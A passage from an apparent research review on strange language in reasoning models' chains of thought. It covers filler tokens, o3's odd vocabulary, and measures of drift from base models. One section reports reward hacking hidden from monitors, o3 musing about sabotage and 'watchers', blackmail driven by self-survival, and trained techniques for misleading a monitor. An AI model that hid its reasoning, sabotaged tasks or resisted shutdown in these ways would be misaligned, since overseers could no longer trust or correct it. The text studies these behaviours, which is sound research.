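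The choice of filler can matter, though. In Brauer and colleagues' test of simple addition, scrambled sequences helped about 10 percentage points less than dots or ordinary counting. An irregular phrase like "vantage illusions parted" might therefore be worse filler than a row of dots or a long, regular repetition of "disclaim", but nobody outside OpenAI can test this on o3.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model strongly favour particular filler without making that filler useful. When Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication and let it choose its own filler, it settled within about 30 steps on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet. The reward didn't score the filler directly. After training, using filler gave no lasting advantage over answering without it. One would expect this result if the word choices were spandrels or random drift, but it comes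 from one model and a narrow task.

Training slightly increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, while its average accuracy improved little. 1a3orn's idea of clearing the context predicts this kind of benefit, because a model that escapes a stale line of thought should try more varied approaches. But the choice of filler accounted for only about one percentage point of the increase, too little to support the idea strongly.

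Researchers could test whether odd words in a chain of thought help through their meaning or by giving the model extra steps of computation. They could replace each odd word with as many dots as the word has tokens, after briefly training one copy of the model on text with the dots and another on text with the odd words, so that neither was at a disadvantage from unfamiliar text. If the copy using dots was as accurate as the other, the words' meaning wasn't helping. If a third copy, trained to work without the dots, was then less accurate, the extra steps were helping.

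### Did o3 learn to hide its reasoning?

1a3orn finds it implausible that a model would write strangely to mislead the people who read its reasoning, unless training rewards or penalizes the content of that reasoning. Without such training, disguising the reasoning would not increase the model's reward.

Fiora (2026), in *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, argues that o3's training did that. In Fiora's account, OpenAI rewarded o3 for solving tasks, even when it cheated, but penalised it for reasoning openly about cheating, and the model then developed language that its monitors couldn't follow. As evidence, Fiora cites o3's frequent mentions of "watchers", its apparent breakdowns and the more ordinary reasoning of later OpenAI models.

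Fiora also points to a paper that OpenAI published around the time of o3's release. It showed that penalising a model for openly planning to cheat can teach it to cheat without saying so, and warned that a model might invent a language its monitor couldn't read. Fiora speculates that OpenAI investigated o3's odd reasoning, found that this kind of penalty had caused it, and wrote the paper as a result.

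The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that OpenAI used it on o3 is circumstantial. A reply to Fiora notes that OpenAI explained the danger of training on the chain of thought in September 2024, when it announced o1, o3's predecessor. This makes a deliberate penalty less likely but doesn't rule out a mistake, since OpenAI later found that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of several newer models. The reply also cites Schoen's alternative explanation, safety training by imitation, which involves no reward for evading a monitor.

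o3 used "marinade" more often on science questions than on alignment tests. As 1a3orn argues, this is evidence against intentional hiding, unless the model wrote strangely everywhere so that strange wording wouldn't reveal when it was hiding something. The word counts are weaker evidence against Fiora's theory, because a habit that began under pressure on programming tasks could spread to chemistry, as mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

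The content of o3's odd passages is a better objection to the idea that their wording is meant to hide its reasoning. o3 writes openly that it could "sabotage" and that it wants to look plausible to watchers. Models trained to evade a monitor have tended to write quite differently. When Baherwani and colleagues penalised Qwen3-235B for revealing reasoning, it produced harmless, empty text. In another experiment, they rewarded it for reasoning that would mislead a second model. It learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", argue for a wrong answer, and still use the first one. Successful concealment can therefore look like ordinary English, while o3's odd wording attracts attention.

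Models can do some work that their visible text doesn't reveal. In a further test, Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but reply "N/A" if the product was odd. Counting to 100 first raised its success on the odd products from 33.5% to 44.5%, without lowering its accuracy on the other multiplications. The counting contained no sign that the model was checking for odd products. But the model was following an instruction, and filler did not significantly improve its results with more complicated rules, so this is not evidence that o3 was hiding a plan.

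### Readable reasoning can be uninformative

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes legibility from coverage. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A chain of thought can have either without the other. If a model writes in clear English that it compared all the options and chose B, the reader learns almost nothing about how it chose. If it writes "vantage marinade, fail five on purpose", half the line is nonsense, but the reader can still see that the model plans to fail deliberately.

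This difference helps explain o3's results in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), which tested how much a second model could infer about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. According to the reply to Fiora, o3 scored about as well as o4-mini and Kimi K2. When each model reasoned for as long as it could, o3 also scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning is much cleaner. The reply concludes that o3's reasoning shouldn't be called obfuscated.

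That is good evidence that o3's odd language didn't generally prevent monitoring. It doesn't rule out concealment in rare cases, because a monitor can score well on average over many tests and still miss a few important ones. Emmons and colleagues similarly warn that measuring how a model reasons by default doesn't replace testing whether it can evade a monitor when it tries.

Even a clear statement in a model's reasoning may have little effect on what the model does. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. Macar and colleagues could easily remove these statements, but removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Likewise, o3's remarks about "watchers" may reveal that it was thinking about oversight without showing that this thought determined its actions.

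Du and colleagues found the same problem in mathematics. In one solution, a model wrote twice, in nearly identical language, that it might have made a mistake. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change, but the second time it found a sign error and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read such solutions were often poor at identifying which steps mattered, especially when the final answer was right.

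*State over Tokens* (2025) describes a model's earlier tokens as a way to carry information from one step of computation to the next, while a person reads the same tokens as English. The information the model carries often matches the English meaning, but it doesn't have to. For example, a dot can hold the number 35 for the model and mean nothing to a reader, and a fluent sentence about checking the work can have no effect on the model's answer.

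## Has the language really left the range of human writing?

The language has mostly stayed within the range of human writing. People also write clipped notes and mix languages, and reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses words that were already likely. The clearest exception is o3, which used some words thousands of times as often as people do, combined them in ways that match no familiar style, and used a few ordinary words with new meanings.

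A language model assigns some probability to every string of tokens, so the base model could in principle have written any of the new text. Whether that text has left the range of human writing depends on how improbable it is. The context and frequency of words matter too, since both are part of the distribution of human text. "Marinade" is an ordinary word in a recipe, but people don't write it every hundred words in a solution to a chemistry problem.

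### Four ways to measure the departure

The easiest measure to calculate is how often a model uses a word compared with web text. For example, o3 uses "marinade" 8,344 times as often. This ratio ignores grammar and word order. A high ratio can also reflect the subject, since any chemistry solution uses "carbon" far more often than the web does. Solutions written by people would be a fairer baseline than the web.

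Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define it for a response y of T tokens to a problem x:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum over t of log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 2 means its uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. If a base model has a high perplexity on a trained model's text, it would rarely have generated that text itself.

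Because perplexity is an average, a few very odd words can have little effect on it. Suppose that the base model has a perplexity of 2 on an ordinary solution of 1,000 tokens. If "marinade" replaces eight of those tokens, and the base model gives it a probability of one in a million each time, the perplexity rises only to 2.22. Repetition is even harder to detect, because after ten occurrences of "disclaim" in a row, a model will give a high probability to another. o3's long loops are among its strangest passages to a human reader, but they could have very low perplexity under a base model.

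The KL divergence per token compares the two models' probabilities directly. If the trained model uses word w at rate p(w) and the base model at rate q(w), then

divergence = sum over all words of p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. To see what o3's "marinade" might contribute, assume that the word makes up one in a million words of ordinary text and treat each word as one token. This base rate is an assumption, since the published ratio doesn't reveal it. At 8,344 times that rate, "marinade" would be 0.83% of the text, or one word in 120. Its contribution would be

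0.008344 × log(8,344) = 0.008344 × 9.03 ≈ 0.075 nats per token

All the other words become slightly rarer, which takes back about 0.008 and leaves a net divergence of 0.067. The result is only as good as the assumed base rate:

| Assumed rate in ordinary text | Rate after an 8,344-fold increase | Contribution of "marinade" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.083% | 0.0075 nats |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.83% | 0.075 nats |
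| 1 in 100,000 | 8.3% | 0.75 nats |

A net divergence of 0.067 nats per word adds up to 67 nats over 1,000 words. If the word choices were independent, that would typically be enough to identify which model wrote the text, at odds of about 10²⁹ to 1.

However, the divergence doesn't show whether a change is strange. A model that began to write "wait" once every 60 words instead of once every 10,000 would score about the same as one with the "marinade" habit, but it would still be writing ordinary English. Researchers also usually give both models the same preceding text before comparing their next-token probabilities. If the trained model has already written three lines of clipped notes, the base model will assign a high probability to a fourth, so the divergence can be low even if the base model would rarely have begun writing notes.

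Counting words cannot detect when a word's meaning has changed. Perplexity and divergence take context into account, so they may rise slightly, but one mildly surprising token barely affects an average over thousands. OpenAI's researchers had to read transcripts to find such words.

Perplexity and divergence also require the base model's probabilities. OpenAI hasn't released o3's base model, so outsiders can calculate only word rates for o3. The evidence from perplexity and divergence comes from open models.

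### Perplexity before and after training

Yue and colleagues randomly chose two problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. For each problem, they sampled 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and 16 from a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. They calculated the base model's perplexity on every solution. The trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, so the base model would have been quite likely to write them.

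That result comes from only two problems, and the training was modest, on grade-school and competition mathematics. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) extends it by sampling 16 solutions per problem across several benchmarks at different stages of training. As training continued, the base model's perplexity on the new solutions kept falling. The trained model also became less likely to write the base model's original solutions, whether right or wrong. Training narrowed the model's output towards the most predictable part of what it could already write.

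*SAGE* (2026) tests a training method meant to make a model explore more varied solutions. With 64 responses to each of two AIME geometry problems, this method produced more high-perplexity responses than standard reinforcement learning did.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a new objective called MaxRL and found three AIME 2025 problems that only the MaxRL version could solve. The 15 correct solutions had very high perplexity under both the base model and a version trained with GRPO. This is a counterexample to the claim that training only produces text the base model was already likely to write. But the paper examined only problems the base model had failed to solve, where a correct solution is likely to have high perplexity anyway. The high perplexity may also come from unfamiliar mathematics rather than unfamiliar language.

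For ordinary GRPO, then, the evidence is that the text as a whole becomes more typical of the base model. It can still contain a handful of strange words, as the example of 2.22 shows. We also can't infer from this evidence what happened to o3, because OpenAI hasn't said which method it used.

### Which tokens change

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy, or how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, at each position in more than a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the positions, which means that one token had nearly all the probability. These positions mostly held word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas. The positions with the highest entropy tended to hold words that change the direction of an argument, such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose".

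A separate experiment tested whether reinforcement learning changed the positions where Qwen3-14B was uncertain. Of the 20% of positions where the trained model was most uncertain, 98.9% were also in the base model's top 20% after 16 steps, 87.5% after 864 and 86.7% after 1,360. Even without a KL penalty, the model mostly remained uncertain at the same positions.

This shows where a model is uncertain about the next word, but not which word it writes. A model could start writing "let's marinade" instead of "let's think" and still be uncertain in the same places.

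*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the token choices of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two versions trained by reinforcement learning, using the trained models' solutions to AIME 2024. One version was trained with SimpleRL, a fairly conservative method, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. At each position, the paper measures the difference between the base and trained models' next-token distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that can't exceed 0.69.

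| | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with almost no divergence | over 98% | over 83% |
| Trained model's first choice was in the base model's top three, where the models differed substantially | over 90% | over 80% |
| Trained model's first choice had a base probability below 1%, where the models differed substantially | almost none | about 5% |

Reinforcement learning therefore mostly changed the ranking of words that were already plausible under the base model. When the base model wrote the solutions with an average of 38 tokens per response taken from the SimpleRL version, its accuracy rose from 8% to more than 25%, the level of the trained model. Many of these tokens looked interchangeable with the ones they replaced to a human reader.

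The last row of the table allows for more odd vocabulary than it seems to. At most 17% of positions in the DAPO version showed noticeable divergence, and 5% of those would be up to 0.85% of the text, about the same share as "marinade" in the worked example (0.83%). A model could therefore use odd words often enough for readers to notice them in every paragraph and still fit the description of sparse changes among mostly familiar words.

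Meng and colleagues also tracked a smaller model and found that the divergence grew throughout training, mainly at a few token positions, so we can't tell from a short run how far a model would diverge in a long one. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning a model on another model's odd reasoning could therefore move its language further from the base model's than the original reinforcement learning would have.

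### New solutions in ordinary words

Much of the debate about what reinforcement learning adds concerns solutions rather than wording. Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

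*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds the same at a smaller scale. It examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after training. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, in a run that had apparently stopped improving, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient marking.

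More recent results are mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics for 200 steps. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the model usually solved fewer competition problems than before training, but on a planning task called BoxNet the share of problems it solved rose from 34% to 51%. The base model had rarely succeeded at BoxNet, so there was more room to improve. In *Scaling Up RL*, a small model similarly gained more on logic puzzles (54.8%) than on mathematics (14.7%) after prolonged training.

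Cheng and colleagues also sorted the solutions by strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model, but 12.7% of its responses used one that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new. A strategy that the base model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

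Even a new strategy doesn't require new language. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. Binary search already has a standard name. Conversely, a model could start writing "marinade" without solving any problem it couldn't solve before.

### A long run with readable reasoning

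The studies of perplexity and individual tokens used fairly short runs, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. The closest recent comparison is Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, a trillion-parameter model trained from a base model without human examples of reasoning. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Ring-Zero* that the share of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. They conclude that training first uncovers abilities that the base model rarely showed, then makes the model use them more reliably.

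Ring's language stayed recognisably human. While working on a question about derived categories, an advanced topic in algebra, the model wrote "I might have a brain fart here". Elsewhere it used the phrase "wing it" and called one of its own ideas "genius". Tang and colleagues suspect that it learned these expressions from internet forums in the base model's training data. They don't compare how often Ring and the base model used them, but the explanation is plausible because people on forums discuss mathematics in this tone. On 90 AIME problems, a language model acting as judge usually rated Ring's reasoning as easier to follow than that of four other models.

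This shows that reasoning can stay readable through a long run, but not that reinforcement learning alone kept it readable. Tang and colleagues say that a simple version of their training produced reasoning that was hard to read. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, they took the shortest correct solutions, removed the parts that the model judged redundant, and went back to the base model to fine-tune it on the result. In later training, another language model decided whether answers were correct. It received the model's response, so it may have seen the reasoning too.

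The KL penalty is unlikely to be the reason. Its weight in the first stage was only 0.0001, a tenth of R1-Zero's, and the second stage had no penalty. As in R1-Zero's training, the reference model was replaced every 400 steps. The penalty did matter for stability, since removing it from the first stage made training collapse in tests on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters.

That smaller model also produced text that clearly wasn't human. Under a loose format rule, it wrote endless garbled text after its answer. Text in that position couldn't harm the solution, and the rule didn't penalize it. The researchers stopped this by giving credit only to responses that ended properly.

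### Language mixing

Mixing languages is mostly within the range of human writing. 1a3orn argues that the stray Chinese in English reasoning comes from bilingual people thinking through problems quickly. The inserted words usually make sense, as 至少 ("at least") did in DeepSeek V3.2's logic puzzle. 1a3orn's most distinctive evidence is a mistake in one chain of thought, which contained the meaningless 也不知到 where the context called for 也不知道 ("also don't know").

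The last characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound in Latin letters and picking a character from a list, so they can easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type this way, so it probably learned the error from text that people had typed. There would be no reason for the error to appear in a newly invented language.

The error is good evidence, but it could have another source. 到 is also a common ending for Chinese verbs, as in 看到 ("see") and 想到 ("think of"), so a model could attach it to the wrong verb without ever having seen this mistake. 1a3orn reports seeing only a few such errors. A larger collection would be more informative, especially if it included characters that differ in tone, which typists would also confuse because this method of typing usually ignores tone.

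DeepSeek's language consistency reward slightly lowered its model's performance, but that doesn't show that the model had invented anything. As 1a3orn points out, the reward would also penalise a model for copying a bilingual mathematician's notes word for word.

The low frequency of non-Latin script is a better reason to doubt that the language has left the range of human writing. GPT-5.3-Codex's rise to 0.55% non-Latin script contributes only about 0.02 nats per token. But bilingual people mix only the languages they know, usually two or three. A chain of thought that drew words from ten languages would be unlike anything one person writes, even if each word were correct. The published figure doesn't show how many languages the model mixes.

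### Telegraphic phrasing

Clipped phrasing has the clearest precedent in human writing, since people drop verbs, articles and spaces in notes. Copying from people would also explain why some of V3.2's abbreviations save letters but not tokens. 1a3orn concluded that the chains of thought of open models always imitate human shorthand.

That conclusion rests on one reader's impression, since 1a3orn didn't compare the chains of thought with a collection of real notes. Researchers could easily make this comparison by collecting people's rough working on similar puzzles and counting the missing verbs and spaces in both. They could also calculate the base model's perplexity on V3.2's notes, separately for the first clipped lines and the later ones.

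Compressed English could also become denser and still be English. 1a3orn notes that a good George Orwell essay is denser with information than a typical chain of thought, yet easy to read. This weakens the argument that models must invent a language to think efficiently. But compressed English may still be hard to read, as Schoen's comparison with hurried phone notes suggests.

### Lexical drift

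o3's word frequencies have clearly left the normal range. Even if a few loops account for much of the ratio for "marinade", no ordinary kind of writing about science would use the word thousands of times as often as the web does. The strings are stranger still. "Vantage illusions parted" isn't clipped English with the small words missing, because adding them back doesn't produce a clear statement. The explanation that works for V3.2's notes therefore doesn't work here, and 1a3orn treats o3's strings as a separate phenomenon.

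Adele Lopez, commenting on 1a3orn's typology, suggests that people may think similar nonsense but keep it to themselves because babbling aloud is embarrassing. If so, o3's reasoning may be closer to human thought than it looks in writing. But a base model learns from what people write down, so it couldn't have copied babble that almost nobody recorded. Some web text, such as spam pages made of random words, is just as disjointed, but nothing published connects o3's particular vocabulary to it.

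Outsiders could run a rough test by measuring the probabilities an open base model assigns to the words in o3's published transcripts. The open model's training text would differ from that of o3's base model, but both would include a large part of the web. The most useful figures would be the probabilities of "vantage" and "illusions" where each first appears in a transcript, before repetition makes them predictable.

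Garbled output from other models is weaker evidence of lexical drift. Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports nonsensical phrases and random words in the reasoning of R1, R1-Zero and QwQ. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* argues that the R1 examples look like "token soup", the nearly random output that R1 produces when a hosting company runs it incorrectly. Token soup is far outside human writing, but it results from a software fault rather than from training.

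This explanation doesn't fit neatly with Jose's finding that models returned to perfect coherence when they answered, because the fault can also garble final answers. Still, R1's better results on another host suggest that the fault was the main cause of its worst passages. o3's case is different because the same few words, such as "marinade", recur across unrelated tasks, which would not happen if its output were random.

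### Semantic drift

o3 probably uses a few words, most clearly "scoreboard" and "aggregator", with meanings that people don't give them, though the sentences around them still read as English. A reader who takes "scoreboard" literally will misunderstand the sentence without noticing anything odd.

1a3orn accepts that models may give words specialised meanings, but says that this falls far short of inventing a new language. 1a3orn is right about this, because the grammar and nearly all the vocabulary are still English. Schoen objects that the changes go beyond giving familiar words a more formal sense.

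Showing that a model copied its unusual words from people doesn't rule out this kind of drift. A typing error shows where a string of characters came from, but a model can learn a word from people and later use it for something else. 1a3orn thinks drift that makes a language neither more nor less expressive is unlikely, but acknowledges not having argued against it.

OpenAI could test whether "scoreboard" has changed meaning by looking at what its models predict after the word. A base model should predict text about points and teams. If later checkpoints of o3 increasingly predict that the scoreboard will check answers or impose penalties, even when the word appears at the start of a passage with no other clues, its meaning has changed inside the model. The result wouldn't depend on how often o3 uses the word or whether it had begun to write about graders more.
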